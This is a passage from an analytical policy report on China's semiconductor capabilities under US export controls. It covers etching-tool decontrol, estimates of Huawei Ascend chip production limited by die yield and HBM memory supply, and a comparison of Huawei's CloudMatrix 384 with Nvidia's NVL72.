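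BIS could instead have asked the Wassenaar members to move the limit to just beyond what its staff had seen in China. Its guidance to exporters, in *Office of Technology Evaluation*, lists modifying a license requirement as a possible result of a positive finding. The Wassenaar members had recently lowered the limit for lithography machines from 95 to 45 nanometers, and BIS put that change into effect in the same May 2015 rule that created the etching exception. A narrower limit for etching machines might have been pointless if the Chinese machine was already much better than 65 nanometers, but BIS did not publish how good it was.

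A defender of full decontrol could also reasonably argue that etching was not what held China back, because lithography was still controlled and an etcher can only cut the pattern it is given. But this argument is incomplete. Chipmakers can repeat etching and deposition steps to produce finer features than their lithography machines can print, so better etchers partly make up for worse lithography. Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, found that Chinese toolmakers were still gaining market share in etching and cleaning tools in 2025, while lithography remained among their weakest segments.

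How close Chinese etchers now come to the best American ones is uncertain. AMEC's chief executive, Gerald Yin, says the company's technology serves processes from 65 down to 3 nanometers, but he has a commercial interest in that claim. TSMC, the leading foundry, based in Taiwan, adopted some AMEC products but later kept the company's equipment out of its 2-nanometer lines. TrendForce attributes that decision to geopolitics, so the exclusion is poor evidence about the machines' quality.

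The Chinese factories of the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix still rely heavily on American etchers. According to Wang (2026), *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools*, both companies reportedly began testing AMEC's machines about two years ago as a precaution against tighter American rules. Samsung denies testing them for its Chinese factories.

AMEC has also begun to challenge BIS's 2023 statement about the newest machines. According to *AMEC liefert die erste Ätzanlage für 3D-Chips an einen Kunden in China* (Seyfferth, 2026), the company shipped its first Primo Domingo, an etcher for gate-all-around transistors and three-dimensional memory, in October 2026. The article gives a laboratory value of 700 to 1, presumably for how much faster the machine removes silicon-germanium than silicon. One delivery would not meet the quantity criterion, and a laboratory value does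 not show how the machine performs in a factory. Still, China may have gone from having no supplier to a first delivery in three years.

Larger numbers will depend on money and parts. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) found that nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not rise. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reported record orders in November and warned that late component deliveries could keep the toolmakers from filling them on time.

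## Huawei's Ascend chips: how many China can make

Huawei is unlikely to give American officials a factory tour like the one that settled the 2014 etching dispute, so outsiders estimate its Ascend output from supply-chain models, leaks about its plans, and teardowns, in which engineers open a chip to see whose parts are inside. Their estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

### The scarcest part sets the limit

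An Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, contains two dies and eight stacks of HBM. Packaging plants join them, and some of the packages fail. An estimator therefore works in two steps:

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages the plants can assemble)

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, applied this reasoning to 2026 for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They expected CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, to produce about two million HBM stacks that year. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs. They gave a range of 250,000 to 300,000 chips, but 300,000 would take 2.4 million stacks. The range also seems to leave out failed packages. The research group Epoch AI, in a 2026 study of Huawei's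 output, assumes that 80 percent of packages work, which would mean 200,000 working chips from two million stacks.

Huawei would have had enough dies for 250,000 chips, which need 500,000 good ones. Each die measures about 665 square millimeters, and a standard wafer fits roughly 80. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, collects estimates that only 5 to 20 percent of Ascend dies work. At 12.5 percent, the middle of that range, a wafer yields ten good dies, and Huawei needs about 4,200 wafers a month for a year. Patel and colleagues put the advanced capacity of SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's dies in China, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Even if only 5 percent of the dies worked, Huawei would need about a sixth of that capacity.

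Yield depends heavily on the size of the die, because a single defect can ruin it and a larger die is more likely to catch one. If defects fall at random, a known yield for a small die gives the yield for a large one:

yield of large die = (yield of small die)^(large area ÷ small area)

Epoch AI uses a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimeters to illustrate how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70 percent of those processors work, the same defect rate would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies working, and about 18 percent of the 910C's dies. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and about 35 percent of those would work. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, about 140, so SMIC would get around 50 good ones per wafer, compared with 14 for the 910C. The 70 percent is an assumption, and SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on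 a newer process that may have more defects. But a company with a weak foundry might choose smaller dies to get more working ones from each wafer, and Epoch AI interprets the new design that way.

Estimators also have to allow for manufacturing time. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips from TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. If so, wafers that SMIC started after April 2026 will not become finished chips until 2027. A forecast of 2026 output that multiplies SMIC's December monthly capacity by twelve would count many chips that won't be finished that year.

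In these models, packaging reduces output mostly because some packages fail. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for other companies for decades, and none of the main estimates treats their capacity as the limit on production.

### Two hundred thousand or eight hundred thousand

On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's Ascend production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000" (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). He was answering lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He also warned them against a false sense of security, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

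Three months later Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, 653,000 of them 910Cs. They called the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI also estimated about 800,000 for 2025.

Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips is hard to judge because "production capacity" can mean several things. If it counts all the chips Huawei would finish, it was probably about four times too low. If it counts only chips made entirely from Chinese parts, it was too high, because Chinese companies made almost no HBM in 2025. It might be close to the number of chips Huawei could have made with SMIC's dies, but estimates of SMIC's contribution differ widely.

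Other estimates for 2025 fell in between. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), gives a range of 300,000 to 400,000 chips, attributed to people familiar with Huawei's plans. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 for 2025.

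McGuire used two scenarios for 2025, a median case of 400,000 chips and a deliberately aggressive case of 800,000. He described 800,000 as double the highest public estimates, although Patel and colleagues had published almost exactly that number in September. He credited SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. That is close to the firm's September forecast for 2026 of chips made with only Chinese memory, so he may have attached it to the wrong year or used an older estimate. His extreme case for 2025 has since become the usual estimate. His argument still holds because it covered that case, in which Huawei produced about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

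### Taiwanese dies and Korean memory

Most of the 805,000 chips probably contained few Chinese parts. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, an intermediary. According to McGuire, TSMC made the dies in 2023 and 2024.

These dies could have supplied all the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count at most about 2.2 million dies in those chips, or 2.8 million if one package in five failed. They still believe SMIC made some of the dies in those chips, because they expected the TSMC dies to last until about the middle of 2026.

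All the teardowns known to IFP in October 2025 had found TSMC dies and HBM from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix. IFP concluded that China might not yet have made Ascend chips domestically in volume. Teardowns are the best evidence available, but engineers have opened only a few chips, and a batch with SMIC dies could have gone to customers who never released one for teardown. McGuire noticed that Huawei's plans showed the Ascend 950 with a lower TPP than the 910C, and thought this could mean that SMIC had made few or none of the older chips. Epoch AI's explanation, that Huawei shrank the dies to raise yield, is compatible with McGuire's.

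China also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The American government announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024 and required full compliance from December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China in all, seven million of them between those two dates. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

Part 768 doesn't apply to AI chips, but its criteria show how much Huawei's use of parts made outside China weakens the claim that China can make its own. Huawei is outside American jurisdiction, so the 910C would meet the non-U.S. source criterion if BIS looked only at who sells the finished chip. But the foreign direct product rule covers TSMC's dies, so Huawei could get them only by evading the control. They are therefore weak evidence of a foreign source, for the same reason that smuggled Nvidia chips are.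 Under the Commerce Department's stricter 1985 rule, the 910C would probably have failed the criterion, along with the European turbines that had GE rotors.

China had a foreign supply of memory from Korea until the end of 2024, when American export controls began to cover it. After that, only smuggled Korean memory could reach China.

Huawei's foreign parts temporarily help its chips meet the sufficient-quantity criterion. BIS accepts inventories as evidence, and the legal measure for China is what its armed forces need. They are very unlikely to need more than 800,000 AI chips a year, regardless of who made the dies. But 800,000 overstates what Chinese factories can make on their own, because it includes chips that rely on parts from TSMC and Samsung. The stockpile would have met the criterion in 2025 but would not have shown that China could meet it in 2027.

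### A quarter of the chips, a twenty-fifth of the computing power

Some estimates of Ascend production are in chips and others are in computing power, so they can seem to disagree even when they are based on the same number of chips. Computing power is commonly given in B300-equivalents, the number of Nvidia B300 chips with the same TPP. IFP counts five 910Cs as one B300.

IFP gathered five analysts' estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, which ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents. The low end converts Commerce's figure of 200,000 chips, assuming all of them were 910Cs, and the high end is SemiAnalysis's estimate. American firms would produce 3.67 million B300-equivalents that year, so the estimates put Huawei's output at 1 to 4 percent of theirs in computing power. That range makes little difference to whether Chinese companies can replace Nvidia's chips, but it might matter to arguments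 about China's military needs, because 200,000 chips could be enough to meet them.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. In computing power, Huawei's chips would total 880,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a 2022 Nvidia chip, and Nvidia's would total 23 million. That puts Huawei at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's output, or 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch AI's margin of error. The gap is wider in computing power because the average Ascend has about 0.6 times the TPP of an H100, while the average Nvidia chip of 2026 has almost four times.

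DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, projected in April 2026 that Chinese companies would have about 13 percent of the world market for high-end AI chips that year. That is consistent with Epoch AI's 4 percent if DIGITIMES counted chips rather than TPP, and the projection also covers companies other than Huawei. A speaker can quote China's share of units to make it sound close, or its share of TPP to make it sound distant.

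TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which often limits how fast a trained model runs, so Epoch AI also compared memory bandwidth. In 2026, Ascends with only Chinese HBM would supply about half a percent of Nvidia's TPP but 1.4 percent of its memory bandwidth.

### Where 1.5 million chips would get their memory

Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate by listing each source of memory and asking how many chips it could supply.

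| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips would have Chinese HBM. Half of the total comes from the 950PR, which has the same dies as the 950DT but cheaper memory, similar to the memory in phones, with half the bandwidth of the 910C's. Patel and colleagues mentioned this design change in 2025 but discounted it, considering such memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei sells the 950PR for the first stage of running a model, when the chip processes the user's text. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic, so slow memory is less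 of a problem.

The 750,000 figure is also the least certain of the large numbers in the table, because it is Huawei's reported production target. Tom's Hardware expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. The match provides less support than it appears to, because both numbers depend on Huawei's plans.

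The 910C figure depends on how much of the memory stockpile Huawei got. Epoch AI starts with 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each and assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or about 166 million gigabytes. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million would make 280,000 chips. If Huawei had got 70 percent of the stacks, the remainder would make only 150,000.

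Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs, assuming that HBM smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save part of its stockpile. It estimated the amount of smuggled HBM by dividing the unusually high revenue of two Samsung memory distributors by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. If smugglers charged more, the same revenue bought less memory and the estimate is too high. Epoch AI calls this part speculative.

Timing has a larger effect than any of these assumptions. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, estimated that CXMT would raise the number of wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI treated those as year-end rates and allowed five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. On that basis, CXMT would have used an average of fewer than 10,000 wafers a month to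 make the HBM for chips finished in 2026. These two adjustments cut Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Without them, it would have credited Huawei with nearly a million such chips.

The main estimates compare as follows:

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 chips | None | "Production capacity" |
| Huawei's plans, via IEEE ComSoc | About 300,000 910Cs | About 600,000 910Cs | Leaks to Bloomberg |
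| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 chips | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM | Supply model |
| IFP, October 2025 | 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | Other analysts' estimates |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 chips | 1 million or 2 million chips | Two scenarios |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips | Memory supply, source by source |

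The estimates in the table are not all independent. IFP calculated that China's HBM production in 2026 could support 275,000 910Cs, exactly the midpoint of Patel and colleagues' range. Epoch AI took its figures for the stockpile and for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis. If SemiAnalysis has misjudged CXMT, most of the published estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### CXMT at the end of 2026

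Wang and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that 35 percent of the memory chips CXMT made for HBM3, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, passed testing before stacking, and that 70 percent of the stacks then worked. Together these give an overall yield of about 25 percent.

Reuters reported a similar figure in October, citing people familiar with the company. According to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), these people put CXMT's yield for the newer HBM3E at 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, the market leader. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* also reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities.

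In late November, Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. That is hard to reconcile with 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, which would need about a million Chinese stacks at four per chip. Downing also reported that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the maker. The HBM could be CXMT's early output, foreign stock, or smuggled memory. A teardown of a 950DT would help considerably in identifying the source.

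Prices also suggest scarcity. Huawei raised the indicated price of the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) in September, 20 to 50 percent above its quotes two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Demand may also have pushed up prices, since Chinese companies were ordering heavily after the AI company DeepSeek released a model adapted to Ascend chips in April. But the people who described the increases blamed the cost of HBM, and Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, which also design AI chips, raised their prices at about the same time.

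Huawei's reported revenue forecast also casts doubt on the number of 950DTs. Tom's Hardware reported earlier in 2026 that the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips that year. Selling 320,000 of the 950DTs at about $25,000 each, the lowest price consistent with the September report, would bring in $8 billion. That would leave $4 billion for nearly 1.2 million other chips, or about $3,400 each, which seems far too little. Huawei may have expected to deliver many of the 950DTs in 2027, since it planned to launch the chip only in the last quarter of 2026.

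*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of the Ascend 960DT, a later chip, to supply their own HBM, the clearest sign that it does not have enough. In February 2027, Huawei's researchers are due to present a custom HBM design with twice the connection width of HBM4, the latest standard type. A conference paper is evidence of engineering skill, but it gives little indication of how many stacks a factory can make.

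China's HBM shortage is partly a business decision, so it is less durable than a shortage caused by missing technology. At the end of 2025, CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers a month and used about 2 percent of that capacity for HBM. Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary memory earned higher margins in 2026 and yielded more than three times as many bits per wafer. Patel and colleagues calculated that CXMT could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of its capacity, once it had installed the equipment to convert its lines. The Chinese government could press CXMT to do this even if it lowered profits, and Wang and colleagues already assume some such pressure in their forecast.

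### SMIC and the other chipmakers

If CXMT solves its problems, SMIC's dies could become the scarcest part. How soon depends on SMIC's capacity, which analysts estimate very differently. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at 7 nanometers and better at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware described a plan to raise 7- and 5-nanometer production fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000.

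At 50 good dies per wafer, even the lower figure of 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate. Those chips need about 2.7 million good dies, allowing for failed packages, or about 4,500 wafers a month. But if only 8 percent of the dies worked, the same chips would take all 20,000 wafers, and SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone processors and chips for Cambricon. The common view that memory limits production therefore assumes that SMIC's yields are not in the single digits, and nobody outside the companies has published a direct measurement for the Ascend 950.

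The best public evidence on SMIC's process comes from the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, examined it in December 2025 and concluded that it was the most advanced chip yet made in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). SMIC had evidently improved its technology despite the controls on chipmaking machines. But a phone processor is a small die, so it can sell in large numbers at a defect rate that would ruin most dies of the 910C's size.

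Patel and colleagues also estimated that without the HBM shortage, Huawei's output would exceed five million 910Cs in 2026. This is an upper limit because it assumes Huawei gets all of China's leading-edge capacity. Five million chips need ten million good dies, and SMIC could supply them from 60,000 wafers a month only if about 17 percent of the dies worked and it made nothing else. A realistic figure would be lower, but probably still well above what Chinese HBM allows. In the 2025 trade talks, the Chinese government asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines, which supports the view that HBM is the tighter limit.

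Other Chinese chipmakers add to the total, but by less than their sales figures suggest. DIGITIMES expected Chinese vendors to ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, up 136 percent from 2025, with Huawei taking more than half of the domestic market. It named Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon as Huawei's main rivals. If Huawei makes 1.5 million of the chips, the other companies account for about 600,000. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that the other companies together made half as many chips as Huawei in 2025.

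Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers compete with Huawei for the same high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as the others grow. Huawei can't use a stack that goes to Cambricon in an Ascend, so an analyst who adds up each company's plans separately will count some of the memory twice. Cambricon's sales for the third quarter of 2026 fell short of expectations as its chip supply tightened.

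### Which forecasts held

There is no public count of Huawei's 2026 output, so earlier forecasts can be checked only against later estimates and reports about shortages. On that evidence, forecasts of memory supply were more accurate than forecasts of the number of chips.

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. That now looks wrong, because Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is nearly twice the 2025 output, and smuggled memory accounts for only a small part of it. The prediction failed because Huawei found a use for slower memory and its stock of foreign HBM lasted longer than they expected. Their forecast for Chinese HBM looks much better, though it may have been too high. They expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimated 240,000, but these numbers are close partly because the 950DT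 takes half as many stacks as the 910C. In stacks, Epoch AI's figure is only about half of the two million that Patel and colleagues forecast, and the November reports suggest that even this may be too high.

Leaked plans for 600,000 910Cs were also too high if Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000 is right, although the new Ascend 950s more than made up the difference. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 falls between McGuire's two scenarios of one and two million. He expected half of the chips to be 910Cs, but the share now looks like less than a third.

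IFP's range for 2026 was too low. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents is about 250,000 B300-equivalents, well above the range's top of 160,000. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, still relied on the old range in June 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that Huawei would probably produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States. His testimony (Feith 2026, in *AI and the American Dream*) used this percentage to argue that the controls were working. That argument would still hold at Epoch AI's figure of almost 4 percent of Nvidia's output. But a reader comparing the two percentages would think Huawei's share had doubled or tripled, when much of the change comes from memory that IFP's sources had left out. The denominators also differ, since IFP counted all American chip companies and Epoch AI counted only Nvidia.

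In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Less than three months later, it asked customers to bring their own memory.

Epoch AI expects that with Chinese HBM alone Huawei will produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. It estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 it expects the memory gap to narrow to about 11 times and Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to about 9 times, so the total gap would still be about 100 times. More Chinese memory would then help Huawei less than it does now,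 because SMIC's process would limit how much computing each chip could do.

Epoch AI considered an optimistic case for 2030 in which China devotes about 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, more than ten times its 2026 output but at most 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Epoch AI calls this scenario rough because it had to guess the specifications of a chip that Huawei has not yet described. The scenario also depends on CXMT moving its wafers to HBM, which the prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing did not mention.

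## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384: whether it matches Nvidia's systems

A foreign availability claim requires Huawei's chips to be comparable in quality to Nvidia's, as well as available in sufficient quantity. Supporters of the claim point to the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips so that they work like one computer. A December letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that White House officials thought it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. That judgment reportedly helped persuade them to allow H200 sales to China. Because the two machines differ greatly in size, the result depends on the unit of comparison, such as the whole system or a single chip.

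### Two ways to build a system

Companies split a large AI model among many chips, which constantly exchange results. The links inside a system are much faster than the network between systems, so engineers try to fit many chips into one system. Nvidia puts 72 chips in a single rack, while Huawei spreads 384 over 12 racks and uses four more racks for the switches that connect them.

Huawei uses optical links because copper cables can join two cabinets at most, as the Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) explained in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) counted 6,912 optical transceivers in the system, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia designed a similar machine with 256 H100 chips in 2022 but never produced it because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted those drawbacks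 because it had no faster chip to use.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | CloudMatrix as a multiple of NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak speed on 16-bit numbers | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Memory | 49 TB | 13.4 TB | 3.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,210 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 550 kW | 135 kW | 4.1 |
| **Per chip:** speed | 0.78 PFLOPS | 2.5 PFLOPS | 0.3 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 186 GB | 0.7 |
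| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 0.4 |
| Power | 1.4 kW | 1.9 kW | 0.8 |
| **Per watt:** speed | 0.54 TFLOPS | 1.34 TFLOPS | 0.4 |
| **Per kilowatt:** memory bandwidth | 2.2 TB/s | 4.3 TB/s | 0.5 |

A PFLOPS is a quadrillion operations a second, or 1,000 TFLOPS. The NVL72 column comes from NVIDIA and from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, which gives 1.87 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. The CloudMatrix power figure is the NVL72's total power multiplied by 4.1, the ratio that Patel and colleagues estimated. All of these numbers are specifications or estimates, not measurements of the machines at work.

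On 16-bit numbers, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has a peak speed of 300 PFLOPS, compared with 180 for Nvidia's NVL72. Nvidia advertises 360 for the NVL72, but that figure assumes the chips can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers being multiplied is zero. Large language models seldom allow this, so 180 is the fairer number.

The comparison also depends on bit length. Huawei's published test results imply that a 910C reaches about 1,500 TFLOPS on 8-bit whole numbers, or 578 PFLOPS for the full CloudMatrix, against 360 for the NVL72. But Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which doubles the NVL72's speed to 720 PFLOPS. The 910C can't, so the NVL72 is about a quarter faster on a model that runs well in 4 bits.

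### Chip, system, energy, cost and country

Nvidia's Blackwell chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of 40,000, more than three times the roughly 12,000 of Huawei's 910C. Export rules set limits for chips, so this chip-by-chip comparison is the closest to the law.

One CloudMatrix 384 has 1.7 times the computing capacity of one Nvidia NVL72. But the size of a system depends on how many chips its maker chooses to connect with fast links. Two NVL72 racks have 360 PFLOPS, more than one CloudMatrix, and use about half the power. Huawei's larger system helps only with work that needs more than 72 chips in one tightly connected group. The House Select Committee on China objected similarly in its letter, noting that Huawei's system comes out ahead only by using more than five times as many chips. The committee called the result a benchmark, although its source had compared specifications.

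A CloudMatrix 384 uses about 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia NVL72s with the same total peak speed. Patel and colleagues consider this a minor problem for China, which has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. A rough calculation supports their view. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $230,000 a year, while owning the equivalent NVL72s would cost a large cloud company about $2 million a year at SemiAnalysis's rate of $1.86 per chip-hour.

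Cost is harder to compare because Huawei publishes no price for the CloudMatrix, but the price of its newer Ascend 950DT chip gives an indication. At September's price of about $37,000, spread over five years, one 950DT costs 84 cents an hour. Its TPP is 8,000, so matching one Blackwell chip takes five, which cost $4.20 an hour before servers and electricity. That is more than twice the Blackwell's $1.86, which covers everything. If memory bandwidth limits the work, two 950DTs match one Blackwell for $1.69 an hour, also before servers and electricity, so the costs are much closer. However, Chinese companies can't legally buy Blackwell chips, so a Huawei system can sell well in China even if it is poor value by world standards.

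Huawei trails Nvidia most in total output, with its 2026 production at about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Even on aggressive assumptions, McGuire expected Huawei to make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the larger systems that follow them by 2027, while Nvidia made almost 300,000 comparable racks. Linking more chips into each system can't close this gap, because it uses more of the parts that China is short of. One CloudMatrix needs 768 dies and 3,072 stacks of HBM, so the two million Chinese stacks that SemiAnalysis once forecast for 2026 would be enough for about 650 systems.

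### Tests of the 910C

The best-known test result for Huawei's 910C is worse than the chip's specifications suggest. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100. He does not say which model or task they ran, and in an appendix he names the H200 instead. The two Nvidia chips have the same TPP, but the H200 has more memory bandwidth, so 60 percent of an H200 would be a slightly better result. The 910C has almost 80 percent of either chip's TPP, so if the finding is right, it does about a quarter less work than Nvidia's chip per unit of peak speed.

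Huawei's engineers published a much better result in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of a CloudMatrix's 384 chips. The chips process the user's text in a stage called prefill, then write the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time in a stage called decode.

| Tokens per second per chip | Prefill | Decode |
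|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's test | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, published test of the open-source program SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's own test | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| H800, DeepSeek's daily service | 4,026 | 1,850 |

In this comparison the 910C reached about 90 percent of the H100's speed, not 60 percent. Its decode speed per unit of peak speed was 17 percent higher than the H100's. Zuo and colleagues had compressed the model to 8-bit numbers, but its scores on 16 benchmarks stayed close to those of DeepSeek's official service, so the speed did not depend on a loss of accuracy.

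Several features of the test favor Huawei. Its engineers, working with the Chinese company SiliconFlow, tuned the software for one model on one machine. They took the Nvidia figures from other people's reports instead of running the chips themselves. The decode figure also assumes that the system correctly guesses an extra token 70 percent of the time, but so does the H100 figure. The H100 took slightly longer per token, which makes high throughput easier, so that difference favored Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* quotes a Huawei scientist who said the purpose of publishing was "to build confidence within the domestic technology ecosystem", so the company was unlikely to publish a bad result.

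The 60 and 90 percent figures could both be right. DeepSeek's figure may describe the performance a capable customer got from the chip, while Huawei's may describe what Huawei itself can get after months of work on a single model.

Both figures compare the Ascend with the H100, not the CloudMatrix with the NVL72. At 60 percent of an H100 each, 384 Ascends match 230 H100s, and at 90 percent they match about 345. A CloudMatrix beats an NVL72 only if each of the rack's 72 Blackwell chips matches fewer than 3.2 H100s on the first figure, or 4.8 on the second. By TPP, a Blackwell matches 2.5 H100s, which would put Huawei ahead. But TPP leaves out the time that H100s in ordinary servers lose exchanging data over slower networks, a delay the NVL72 avoids. NVIDIA projects a thirtyfold gain over the H100 for running a trillion-parameter model at conversational speed. That is a seller's projection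 for a favorable task, but a fivefold gain would be enough to put the NVL72 ahead on either figure.

A direct test would run the same model on the CloudMatrix and an Nvidia system. Zuo and colleagues did not do this. When Huawei showed the CloudMatrix in Shanghai in July 2025, its staff declined to give further details, according to TechSpot's *Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 could outpace Nvidia in the AI race, study suggests*. The result of a single test would go out of date quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, reported that performance on DeepSeek's newest model rose a hundredfold within 26 days, presumably because of better software.

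### Software, breakdowns and training

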